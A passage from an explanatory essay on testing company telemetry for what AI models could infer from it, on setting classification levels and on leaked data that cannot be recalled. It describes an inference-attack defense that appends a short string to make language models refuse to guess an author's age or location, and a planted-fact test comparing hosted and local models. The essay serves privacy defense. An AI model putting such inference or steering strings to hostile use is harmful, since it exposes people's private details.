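An inference test could easily label almost everything sensitive. If each of 100 questions has an independent 5% chance of seeming answerable by luck, 99.4% of harmless data sets would seem to answer at least one. To bring that down to about 5%, the tester would have to count a question as answerable only when luck alone would produce the result less than once in 2,000 tests. The data owner also has to decide how large an improvement on guessing matters, which is a judgement about harm rather than statistics.

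Used carefully, the test could also reduce overclassification. If several strong readers learn nothing from a data set, its owner has a reason to lower its classification level. A label that lists the question, the readers and their scores would avoid Pozen's objection to the mosaic theory, because anyone could challenge the label by repeating the test.

The result still depends on which readers are tested. In Al Ameen's experiments on invented people, adding decoys to their records halved the correct answers from the program the decoys were designed to mislead, but the effect didn't carry over to a second program. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, rewrote people's posts and added a short string of words that made models refuse to guess the author's age, location and other details. This cut the accuracy of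 open models from about 50% to below 5%. The string works only on models that react to it, and anyone who notices it can delete it.

A company that tests its logs with a local model may underestimate what a thief could infer with a better one. Testing with a leading hosted model would send its most sensitive logs to a provider. The company could instead generate artificial logs in the same format, plant facts in them, and give them to both the hosted and local models, while letting only the local models read the real logs. If the hosted model finds many more of the planted facts than the local models do, the company should raise the classification level of the real data.

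Repeating such a test needn't cost much. Al Ameen paid between $0.03 and $2.73 to give one language model the records of all sixteen invented firms, and $4.25 for the queries in the whole coarsening experiment. Telemetry is far larger than those records, so a company would have to use samples or let an agent search the data. The company could repeat the test twice a year and whenever it adds a data source, gives an agent a new tool or adopts a much stronger model.

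### Copies that nobody can recall

A new label protects only the copies a company still controls. It has no effect on stolen copies and little effect on those a former supplier has kept. The search logs AOL released in 2006 are still available to researchers and their AI agents.

A company can replace a leaked access key in minutes, but it can't replace an employee's leaked medical history. After MiniMax's notice, Atlas Cloud, which resells its models, advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to the affected models as exposed and to revoke whatever had leaked.

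Companies should apply a stricter test to telemetry before releasing it outside the company than before sharing it internally. They can test internal data with the best models available today and tighten access if a later test shows that a model can infer too much from it. Before releasing data, they should assume that a more capable model than any they can test will read it, and remove every field the recipient doesn't need.
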